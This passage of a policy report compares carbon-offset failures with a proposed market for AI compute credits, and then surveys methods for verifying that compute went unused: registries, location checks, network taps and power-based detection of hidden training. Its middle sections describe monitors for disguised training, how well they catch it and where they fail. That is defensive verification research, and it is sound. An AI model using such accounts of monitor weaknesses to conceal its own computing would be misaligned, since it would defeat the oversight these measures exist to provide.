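These figures come from projects that account for 19% of the credits from the main programmes and are not a random sample, so they may not represent the rest. Where a study found no statistically significant reduction, Probst and colleagues counted the reduction as zero. This may understate the reductions, since a small effect can escape detection. But they also left out some errors that would lower the share further, such as two projects claiming the same tonne. Several of them also wrote the studies they combined, so their result isn't an independent check on that work.

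TechCabal's *Selling the absence of smoke* (2026) reports an even more pessimistic estimate, from a team led by the climate scientist Joseph Romm, that less than 10% of offsets deliver real and lasting cuts. But such an average doesn't explain why some kinds of credit failed and others mostly didn't, which someone designing a new market needs to know.

### Wind farms and forests that needed no payment

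The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a United Nations scheme that let projects in developing countries, including Indian wind farms, sell credits to countries with emission targets. *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examines how many of these wind farms needed the money. It looks for farms that investors built without credits even though they were worse investments than the farms with credits, for example because they were in less windy places or farther from an electrical substation. If investors built the worse farm without credits, they would very likely have built the better one without them too.

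Mirova's *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, an investment firm's summary of the research, reports a sample of 1,346 farms, 476 of which had registered for credits. Calel and colleagues estimate that at least 52% of the credits went to farms that investors would very likely have built anyway. The true share could be higher, because the method identifies such a farm only if there is a clearly worse one to compare it with. It could be lower if the farms without credits had some advantage that the data don't show, such as a cheap loan.

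In a press release, the London School of Economics applied the 52% rate to the whole CDM and estimated 6.1 billion tonnes of added carbon dioxide. That claim is much weaker because it assumes every kind of project had the same problem as Indian wind power.

Even if the electricity meters at these wind farms were accurate, it was a mistake to assume that the farms would not have been built without credits. Credits brought in little money compared with electricity sales, and their price varied too much for a bank to rely on, so they were unlikely to decide whether a wind farm went ahead.

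American forest owners could also earn credits without changing how they managed their land. California's programme often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. One study reviewed by Probst and colleagues examined 90 projects and found that their land had been logged less than average for decades. The forests held more carbon than the baseline before the owners joined, so the owners could sell credits for the difference. This is the adverse selection described in the previous section, and it happened in a programme with public rules and outside auditors.

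### Forecasts of deforestation

Projects that prevent deforestation need a forecast of how much forest would otherwise disappear. Project owners have often made this forecast by extending past trends, and it then stays fixed for about ten years. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the forecasts of 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries.

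For each site, they chose similar unprotected areas and weighted them so that their combined rate of forest loss matched the site's in the years before the project. Economists call this weighted combination a synthetic control. Its forest loss after the project began estimates what the site would have lost without protection. Unlike a forecast, this estimate takes account of later events that affect the whole region, such as a fall in the price of beef.

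The researchers started with 31 sites, since some projects had more than one, and dropped five that had no good match for comparison. Of the other 26, only six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The owners of the 18 projects with enough public information about their baselines had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

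West and colleagues suggest that some owners misjudged the future, that the fixed baselines went out of date, and that some owners may have inflated their forecasts to earn more. Their method can show that a baseline was too high, but not which of these was the reason.

These figures come from a preprint. The version that the journal *Science* later accepted, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, reaches the same overall conclusion. Verra, the organisation whose standard had certified the projects, had a reputation to defend and responded immediately. Its reply, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), called the conclusions unreliable and objected, among other things, that the researchers claimed to cover 26 projects when 93 were on Verra's registry. That is a fair objection to applying the result to every forest project, but it doesn't explain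 why the projects in the sample did so badly.

A more serious challenge is a competing estimate from a group led by Guizar-Coutiño, which compared small squares of land inside and outside a partly different set of forest projects. Probst and colleagues calculate that 42% of the credits were real using that group's figures, and 8.2% using those of West and colleagues, which include an earlier study of Brazil. For the 26 projects that both groups examined, the shares were closer, at 18.5% and 10.5%, so most of the disagreement seems to come from which projects each group included.

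The two groups agree much less about individual projects. Their estimates for the same project had a correlation of only 0.4, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. West and colleagues' own estimate of the average reduction in Peru was 686 hectares a year with one set of comparison areas and 1,269 with another. Such comparisons can show that a programme as a whole has issued too many credits, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular credit represents a real reduction.

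The calculation also depends on the owner's estimate of how much carbon each hectare holds. A study of 12 projects found that the owners' estimates were 23% to 30% higher than those in the scientific literature.

### Counting stoves that people didn't use

An efficient stove saves carbon only if someone cooks on it. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, recalculated the credits of 51 stove projects in 25 countries, replacing doubtful inputs with values from independent research. The projects had received 26.7 million credits, but the recalculation supported only about 2.9 million. They had therefore received 9.2 credits for every tonne they saved (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

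Most of the projects measured stove use by surveying households. One common method is to ask whether the household has used the new stove in the past week or month. A "yes" counts as full use for the whole crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if the household says it also used the old stove. The interviewers work for the project, and people tend to give the answer the interviewer seems to want.

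On average, the projects reported that 86% of their stoves were in use and that the households using them cooked 98% of their meals on them. Together, these figures imply that the stoves were used for 84% of the meals they could have cooked. Independent studies of similar projects found that only 58% of stoves were in use and that households cooked 52% of their meals on them, which implies 30%. So a project that relied on surveys could overstate the use of its stoves almost threefold, even if it made no other mistake.

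The next step is to convert stove use into fuel savings, which several methods do by comparing the efficiency of the old and new stoves. If a new stove turns 30% of the energy in wood into useful heat and the old one turned 10%, the household needs only a third as much wood, a saving of 67%. If the old stove was actually 15% efficient, the saving is 50%. For years the CDM's standard assumption was that a wood stove is 10% efficient, and in 2022 its experts recommended 15%.

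The project must also estimate what share of the wood would not have grown back. Only this share should earn credits, because new growth would reabsorb the carbon from the rest. On average, the projects' estimates were three times as high as the published ones that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used. This was the largest single source of excess credits.

An odd CDM rule reduced the number of credits by calculating emissions as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels instead of wood. This reduction wasn't enough to cancel out the other errors.

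Gill-Wiehl and colleagues didn't measure stove use in these homes, so a well-run project may have done better than their averages suggest. But a small experiment on a CDM project in India is consistent with their findings. The researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned. Of the households with new stoves, 40% kept using the old one as well.

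Projects that measured fuel directly, through meters or sales records, did far better, receiving about 1.5 credits for each tonne saved. The range of 0.6 to 2.4 includes 1, so the credits may have been accurate. This estimate comes from only three projects, all using wood pellets. The remaining excess came from estimates of regrowth and from households that cooked more once they had a better stove.

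### Factories that made gas to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned thousands of credits. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas. The same was true of SF6 (sulphur hexafluoride), so a factory could make money by producing more waste.

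Carbon-market researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian factories sharply increased their output of two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6, once producing more could earn them more credits. The increase was moderate for HFC-23 and enormous for SF6, with waste levels up to 85 times the UN climate panel's standard values.

Suppose a factory normally produces 100 tonnes of waste gas. It raises this to 600 tonnes, destroys all of it and claims credits for 600. An inspector reading the gauges would find nothing wrong, because the factory did produce and destroy 600 tonnes. But only 100 tonnes would have escaped without the scheme, so only one credit in six represents a real reduction, which is close to the estimate for SF6 in the table.

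Factories in the CDM had the same incentive. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) presented evidence that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the factories made. Two of them produced less waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits for it. Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for waste gas, so that factories would earn nothing for any they produced above it. The CDM's board revised its method, but by then demand for credits had fallen, and most of the factories stopped claiming them before the new method applied.

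### Surplus units under the Kyoto Protocol

The Russian factories sold their credits through Joint Implementation, a scheme for projects in countries with their own emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Each of these countries held a fixed number of allowances and had to cancel one for every credit it issued, a safeguard that the CDM lacked.

Suppose a country holds 100 allowances and would emit 100 tonnes. It issues 10 credits for a project that achieved nothing and cancels 10 allowances. It now has to cut 10 tonnes elsewhere to stay within its target, so the buyer can emit 10 tonnes more without raising the total. Because the country has to make up for bad credits with its own cuts, its government has a good reason to check projects carefully.

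Now suppose the country would emit only 70 tonnes, which leaves it 30 spare allowances. It cancels 10 of them without cutting its emissions. The buyer emits 10 tonnes more, so total emissions rise by 10 tonnes.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about 95% of Joint Implementation's almost 872 million credits came from countries with a large surplus of allowances. They judged that about three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions, and that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

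National governments themselves oversaw 97% of the projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. Many Ukrainian projects claimed credits for preventing fires in heaps of coal waste, and many projects in both countries were under way before their owners thought of selling credits. Zhezherin said it was "like printing money". Germany took part in the same scheme but had a tougher target, so it stood to lose from issuing bad credits. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports that German projects had to meet very strict criteria.

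Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that oversight by the host country alone isn't enough. The German case suggests that host oversight can work if the host loses something when a credit is false. A compute market could use the same safeguard by making S cancel an allowance for each credit it issues, but this would work only if the cap were tight enough to leave S with no spare allowances.

### Bad estimates and invented reductions

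Most of the excess credits described so far didn't require anyone to lie. The rules often let owners choose between methods or data sources, and owners tended to choose the ones that produced the most credits. Better estimates of how much wood grows back had been available for eight years, yet every stove project Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined used a higher figure. Some projects had records of the fuel their customers bought but left them out of the calculation.

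Fraud means reporting something the seller knows to be false. In October 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission settled a case against CQC Impact Investors, an American company that ran cookstove projects. The regulator found that the company had reported false information about its stoves and obtained millions of credits it was not entitled to. This company and an honest one using weak surveys could both claim that 86% of their stoves were in use. A stricter survey would correct the honest company's figure, but a company willing to make up answers could do the same on the stricter survey.

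Germany's rules let fuel suppliers meet part of their climate obligations with credits from projects at oil fields abroad. In 2024 German authorities were investigating Chinese projects that they suspected either did not exist or had been running before their owners applied for credits. A project that was already running may have cut emissions by exactly the amount claimed, but the credits didn't cause the cut. Someone who visits the site could discover that a project doesn't exist, but could still miss that it was running before its owners applied.

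KOKO Networks collapsed in January 2026 after Kenya's government refused to authorise the carbon credits it wanted to sell abroad. The company sold ethanol stoves and fuel to more than a million Kenyan households at a large discount, and relied on carbon credits to make up the difference. Down To Earth's *Kenya’s latest carbon credit crackdown reveals questionable practices, players’ sneaky ways* quotes Tom Price, a climate and energy policy specialist, who praised the government for exposing inflated claims. Price may be right about the claims, but the refusal doesn't prove it. TechCabal's *Koko’s collapse exposes fault lines in Kenya’s carbon market* (2026) reports that Kenya's trade minister gave a different reason, which was that one company could not take up the country's whole allocation.

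### What worked better

Kollmuss and colleagues examined the six largest project types in Joint Implementation and found that one was of high quality overall. These projects destroyed nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas released when factories make nitric acid. Factories usually have no reason to destroy such waste gases unless someone pays them or a law requires it, so there is little doubt that the projects were additional. Under the CDM, the older rules for nitric acid projects carried some risk of too many credits, but Probst and colleagues think the latest version probably gives projects fewer credits than their reductions justify.

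The HFC-23 projects also did fairly well on this test. About two-thirds of their credits were real, even though some factories could earn more credits by producing more waste gas. The best results seem to come from projects that make no financial sense without credits, where someone can measure the result and the seller can't raise its own baseline.

Verra and the Gold Standard, two large carbon programmes, no longer accept wind farms in most countries. For forests, West and colleagues recommend baselines that follow what happens in comparison areas, though they warn that this could fail if somebody damaged those areas to make a project look better, or if no suitable areas were left. By 2021 Verra was considering rules that would allow such baselines. West and colleagues also see promise in having government agencies set one baseline for a whole region, so that owners no longer write their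 own.

Not every programme has made these changes. The Global Carbon Council, a newer one, still accepts wind farms. VoxDev warns that China, India and the Paris Agreement's trading system all allow credits under rules similar to the CDM's and could repeat its mistakes.

Losing trust in credits altogether would also do harm. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) describes a commentary by two British scientists, Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, who feared that companies would stop paying for forest conservation if they expected accusations of greenwashing. Some of that money protects forests. In Peru, half the sites that West and colleagues tested had significantly less deforestation than their comparison areas.

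### Which failures could recur for compute

Compute is much easier to measure than cooking. Data centres already record chip-hours, so a market in compute credits could avoid the survey errors that inflated stove credits, which can arise when people give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Compute credits would also avoid a problem with forest credits, where a fire can release the stored carbon years after the owner sold the credits. An idle chip-hour can't be used later, although the developer may do the postponed work in other hours.

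But in the formula that Probst and colleagues use, a meter measures only P, the amount that S actually used, and not B, the amount it would otherwise have used. When S could power only 75 units and cut its use to 70, the real share of its 30 credits was (75 − 70)/30, or one in six, however accurate the meter was. That share is about the same as for the carbon credits. If S also rented 5 units from a provider outside the scheme, L would be 5 and none of the credits would be real.

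The failures of wind-farm and forest credits are mainly a warning against baseline-and-credit schemes for compute, because nobody has to estimate B under a fixed cap. The surplus in Joint Implementation shows that caps can also fail, since every credit there came from a country with a fixed number of allowances.

Sellers could also exploit a choice of conversion factors, as stove projects did. Suppose the scheme counts FLOPs and lets developers estimate them from chip-hours, using any figure in Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35% of top speed. If S assumed 35% for its baseline and 15% for its reported use, it would show a 57% cut without reducing its chip-hours. The regulator can prevent this by setting one figure for both years.

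The Russian factories are a reason to take seriously the risk, discussed in the previous section, that developers would run useless work to raise their baselines. Wasted compute may be harder to spot than wasted gas, because an outsider can't easily tell a pointless experiment from an unsuccessful one. Wasting compute also costs more, unless the chips would otherwise stand idle.

Mistakes in a compute market might also be harder to discover afterwards. Calel and colleagues had more than a thousand wind farms to compare, and West and colleagues could search whole countries for similar forest. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and they have grown at very different rates. If S used 70 units last year, there may be no similar developer outside the scheme to show whether it would otherwise have used 75 or 100.

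Fraud would also take a different form. A dishonest carbon seller can invent a project, which an inspector can discover by visiting the supposed site. A dishonest seller of compute credits would hide chips that exist, and visiting the data centres S has declared would not reveal any undeclared data centres.

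## Verifying that compute was not used

A developer that wants to prove it trained a model can produce the model, the training logs and the electricity bill. To prove that it left 30 units of compute unused, S has to account for every chip it controls over the whole year. Records covering 95% of the chips don't settle the matter, because the other 5% could have done the work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions, and lists the size and speed of computing resources among the claims it should cover. But unused compute leaves nothing to examine, so a verifier has to work it out by subtraction:

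use = what all of S's chips could have done − what S can show they left undone

A chip missing from the list makes the first term too small, and an hour wrongly recorded as idle makes the second too large. Both mistakes understate S's use and give it more credits to sell.

Two reviews set out the available methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose and by how close they are to working. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and checking what the known chips do. Much of this work is about treaties, where the opponent may be a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory. A company that sells credits is usually a less capable opponent, and a court can order it to hand over its records, but it earns money from every unit of compute it fails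 to report.

### Listing the chips

A chip registry would record each AI chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. This looks feasible for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three make the memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how some pass from Nvidia through distributors to a scattered network of resellers, where paperwork is hard to follow and can be false. They suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, create a registry. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new research. Neither review estimates the cost.

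A trusted server can check a chip's registered location by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is near the server. Researchers have tried a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald, citing an earlier study, put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same study for a total below $1 million over several years. Either way, the cost is small compared with the price of the chips.

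For compute credits, though, location checks are limited because they work only when a chip is switched on and connected. They can then show that a running chip is in the wrong place. A chip that doesn't respond may be off, or it may be working on a separate network, so the check can't confirm that it is idle.

S would also have to declare its data centres, the chips in each and everything it rents. Data centres that hold a special US authorisation to import chips must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Declarations cost little and give the verifier something to test, but on their own they show only what S has chosen to list.

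### Accounting for their time

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers estimate each customer's FLOPs from usage logs and compare the estimate with the chip-hours billed. Ansari rates cloud records as usable today. The records cost little because providers already keep them, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents from another provider. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect that providers would need to share information about their customers.

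A meter on the chip itself would cover both owned and rented hardware. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and the operator can access them through software. Ansari reports an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. One design would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip and take up less than 1% of its area, but nobody has built a working prototype.

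Electricity meters outside the chip avoid this wait, and the operator's software can't alter their readings. They show very clearly when a large machine is off. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that they reveal much less about how much a running machine has computed. The energy per operation depends on the data, the numerical precision and the chip's voltage, so the same energy use can reflect very different amounts of computing.

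Network monitoring tracks the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all of this traffic. It would need to sit on every external link without noticeably slowing the service to customers. The record could show that a supposedly closed site was answering users. According to the paper, the device doesn't directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results, and permitted traffic can conceal information. Low traffic is also weak evidence that chips were idle, because a training run can go on for weeks with little outside communication.

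If the scheme covers only training, or only inference, the verifier also has to know which kind of work the chips were doing. In April, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms about training. Researchers have since begun to study this, and their results are better than those for measuring the quantity of compute.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector trained without examples of that disguise still identified the training at least 99% of the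 time.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead gave a monitor a reference recording of only permitted work and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained forbidden training, including training under five disguises. The weakness is that a corrupt reference recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

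Those two methods need a sensor on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that needs only one meter for a whole facility, though it has been tested only on simulated power data. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Even at the 0.1% rate, a regulator that checked 100 honest facilities every day would have to investigate about 37 false alarms a year.

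Software can also classify workloads from data that the chip routinely reports about itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses 152 workloads, 59 of them disguised training. It notes that an earlier method identified inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but added at least 1,200% overhead, which no commercial data centre would accept. Using the chip's routine reports avoids that overhead but requires trusting hardware that the operator controls.

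None of these methods would separate safety research from capabilities research, because both can involve training.

Finally, the verifier can rerun a random sample of S's recorded jobs on hardware it trusts. Ansari describes schemes in which the developer saves snapshots of a model during training, so that the verifier can repeat a short stretch and compare the result. Reruns can reveal jobs that were larger than S recorded. If S understated 5% of its jobs, about 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rerunning 1% of S's work would take 0.7 units of compute. But reruns can't detect jobs that S left out of its records, and S would have to show its code and data to somebody. Ansari thinks these schemes still need research before anyone could use them on the largest training runs.

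### Inspections and undeclared chips

Governments can already send inspectors to a data centre to count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and they recommend that inspectors also test whether the machines work. They cite a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China.

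A cheaper check would be to choose chips at random from a registry and require their owners to send them in within a day or two. This would add little disruption, since data centres already replace chips that fail. The operator of one American fleet of 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

These checks test whether the chips on S's list are where S says they are, but they don't reveal chips that S never listed. The International Atomic Energy Agency had this problem in Iraq, where it relied heavily on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that checks on monitored chips can't rule out research in secret data centres.

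Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner and identified the data centres that house about 15% of the total. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large sites without anyone's permission. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but none below that size. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding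 smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study and that deliberate concealment might hide larger sites.

A hidden site matters more for credits when the seller is small. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a hidden site with 10,000 would add 0.6% to its computing power. If S's 100 units are the output of 50,000 H100s, the same site could do 20 units of work, two-thirds of the reduction S is selling. A search that is good enough for the largest developers could therefore be useless for a small one. But a domestic regulator has evidence that satellites can't provide, such as chip makers' invoices, S's accounts and employees willing to report a hidden site.

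### A record for each credit

All this evidence has to be attached to something that B can buy. Suppose S claims its 30 credits by switching off one hall of a data centre for a year. The registry entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers | S-2027-01 to S-2027-30 |
| Quantity | 30 units, adjusted for the type of chip |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Site | Hall 2 of S's data centre, with the serial number of every chip |
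| Meter evidence | Hourly power readings and dates of inspections |
| Seller's total use | 70 units, including rented chips |
| Responsible firm | S, which decides what these chips do |
| Retirement | 15 February 2028, to cover B's use in 2027 |

The serial numbers stop S from selling the same credits to both B and C, and the retirement date stops B from using them twice.

A registry needs a different check to stop a cloud company and its customer from both selling credits for the same idle compute. Suppose S rents the hall from a cloud company, leaves it idle and claims 30 credits, and the cloud company then claims 30 credits for the same hall. The two batches would have different serial numbers, so a registry that checked only those would accept both. A registry that also compares sites, chips and periods will find the overlap and reject the second claim. The credits belong to S, the responsible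 firm on record.

Now suppose that S ends its contract and the cloud company rents the hall to another developer, D. S really is using less, but the chips are running. Under a cap that covers D, this causes no problem, since D needs allowances for its own use. In a baseline-and-credit scheme, D's work could cancel the reduction that S sold. The registry can catch this by requiring the cloud company to account for the whole site:

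installed chip-hours = customers' use + the company's own use + idle time + repairs

If the installed chips could supply 100 units and the entries add up to 130, somebody has counted 30 units twice. The regulator can't tell from the equation who did it, but will know which site's logs to examine. Ansari describes a design for a security processor that would follow operations across chips and count each one only once. If built, it could eventually automate some of this checking.

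The seller's total compute use matters as much as the evidence about the hall. S could keep Hall 2 switched off all year and move the work to another site, and every statement about Hall 2 would still be true. No credit can be verified in isolation, because B is buying a claim about everything S did. Under a cap, the regulator could skip the hall and check only that S's total use doesn't exceed its remaining allowances.

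The record also can't show what S would have done without the scheme. If S had enough electricity for only 75 units, as in the earlier example, the entry would be the same, even though only 5 of the 30 credits would represent a reduction.

### When measurements are uncertain

Suppose the verifier finds that S used 70 units but can be sure of this only to within 10. S may have used as much as 80, so its allowance of 100 secures only 20 credits:

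secure credits = allowance − (measured use + possible error)

If the registry issues all 30 credits and S's true use was 80 units, then B's 130 units bring the total to 210, which is 10 over the cap of 200. An error of 10 units is only a seventh of S's measured use, but it puts a third of the credits in doubt. That share grows as the reduction gets smaller. If S had cut its use by only 10 units, the same error would put all the credits in doubt.

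In a baseline-and-credit scheme, the baseline also comes from measurements, so it may add a second error. If each figure could be wrong by 10 units in S's favour, only 10 of the 30 credits are secure. Using the same meter in both years helps if it always reads low by the same proportion, since part of the error then cancels.

Random errors shrink as the verifier takes more readings, but the uncertainty about energy per operation does not, because S controls some of its causes. Kimpson and colleagues tested how large it is on Nvidia's A100. They define β as the most computing that could be hidden behind a given power reading, divided by the amount the machine could have done in the declared number format:

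β = (highest possible use − declared use) / full capacity

β can exceed 1, because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. The table applies the worst-case values to S, supposing that its chips could do exactly 100 units of work in a year. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest β | Secure credits out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 0 |
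| The energy that the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 0 |
| Any hidden work resembles the AI work tested | 0.071 | 23 |
| The chips were warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 24 |

The first value is an upper limit that may not be achievable. But in one of the researchers' tests, the hidden work came to at least 0.41 of capacity, which would also wipe out S's credits. The second row depends on knowing how fast the chips ran, and no method of checking that is ready for use. Without it, rerunning the work improves the estimate very little. The measurements come from one type of chip and its own energy counter, and the researchers leave open how to extend the calculation to a whole data centre. So the table can't be used to predict what a real audit would find, but it does show that a power meter alone is far from enough to support a credit.

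S could avoid most of this uncertainty by switching chips off. If it turns off 30 of every 100 and the scheme counts chip-hours, the rest can't use more than 70 units, however heavily S uses them. The verifier no longer needs to know what they were computing, only that the 30 stayed off and that S had no other chips. Seals, inspections and ordinary power meters are enough to show that the 30 stayed off. This would work less well if the scheme counted FLOPs, because training usually runs well below the chips' top speed and S could get more operations from the chips still running. A market in chip-hours from identified, switched-off chips is therefore much closer to being practical than a market in general reductions. However, S would lose the use of those chips at busy times, so it would want a higher price.

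### Sulphur dioxide and the Surat experiment

Pollution markets have solved a similar measurement problem. The US Acid Rain Program, which began trading in 1995, capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and gave each station allowances measured in tons. Coal-fired units had to install smokestack monitors to measure the concentration of the gas and the flow of exhaust. Operators reported hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency and regularly tested their monitors against a standard method. At the end of each year, the agency compared each station's emissions with its allowances. A station with too few allowances paid a fine of $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each excess ton and lost allowances from the following year.

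The rule for missing data would suit a compute market especially well. When a monitor stopped working, the operator had to fill the gap with an estimate from earlier readings rather than record zero, and the more often the monitor failed, the higher the estimate had to be. The operator therefore had to use more allowances when its data was missing. An equivalent compute rule would treat every hour that S can't account for as an hour of full use, which would give S a reason to pay for good meters. In the error example, S would get 20 credits and could earn the other 10 only by producing better evidence.

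*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Nearly all of the stations complied. The whole fall can't be attributed to the market, because cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal more attractive. There was no comparison group to separate the two effects.

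An experiment in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India, did have one. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 317 factories, most of them in textiles. All the factories were to have monitors that continuously measured the particles leaving their chimneys. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a market with a cap and tradable permits, while the others stayed under the existing limits on the concentration of pollution.

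The factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, while the factories outside the market met their limits only 66% of the time. Monitoring alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same monitoring requirement, but the factories in the market also had to pay for what the monitors recorded. The researchers also estimate that trading reduced the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11%.

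The Surat experiment is encouraging because it shows that a regulator with limited resources can run such a market. Its fixed cap also made baselines unnecessary. But the regulator already knew where the factories and their chimneys were, so the experiment did not test whether a market can work when sellers may have undeclared sites, which is where the evidence for compute is weakest.

### Whether compute is as easy to measure as smoke

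Christoph's comparison between cloud billing and smokestack monitoring depends on the cloud company's incentives. A cloud company that leaves an hour out of its records also leaves that hour off the bill, so it loses money by helping a customer hide compute use. A developer that measures its own chips only gains from under-reporting. Whether an auditor could take the cloud company's place depends on who pays the auditor.

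A smokestack monitor measures the gas that the law limits, whereas a power meter measures electricity, from which someone has to infer the computing. A power station is also very hard to hide or move, while a developer can send its work to another country in minutes. A milder version of this problem arose in the Acid Rain Program. Its first phase covered only some power stations, so utilities had to account for generation that they shifted to uncovered stations.

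In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, which he says would require declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. He argues that any such system would still require the parties to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for classifying work. He also says that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist.

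Friedman's argument also applies to credits, but it is weaker within one country. There, S and B don't have to trust each other's government, and a court can settle their disputes. Friedman accepts that large data centres are easier to observe than ordinary software development, and he supports limited inspections of declared sites. His objection is therefore weaker against a market that covers a few large sites under a single regulator than against a worldwide one.

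The internet-policy scholar Mueller, whom Ansari describes as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computers in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. If developers could train the most capable models on scattered ordinary machines, a list of S's AI chips would no longer show what S was doing. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The most advanced models are far larger, and Ansari finds it unclear whether the method can scale to them. For now, Mueller's objection is mainly a reason to review a market's scope regularly, but it could become decisive if scattered training becomes able to produce the most advanced models.

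Hooker, another critic whom Ansari discusses, doubts that compute is worth limiting at all, because its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Measuring compute more accurately would not resolve this objection.

The most useful next step may be a trial. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that government and industry build a "fully verifiable data center" and hardware test sites. A trial there could include a simulated credit claim, in which one team runs a secret amount of computing and another tries to measure it. The second team's error would show how many of S's 30 credits a real registry could safely issue.

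## Verifying credits for safety measures

Compute credits are based on a physical quantity, even if it is difficult to measure. For safety credits, the scheme's designers first have to choose what to measure. They could measure the money or compute a developer spent on safety, the procedures it carried out, or how much it lowered the risk.

### Spending, procedures and risk

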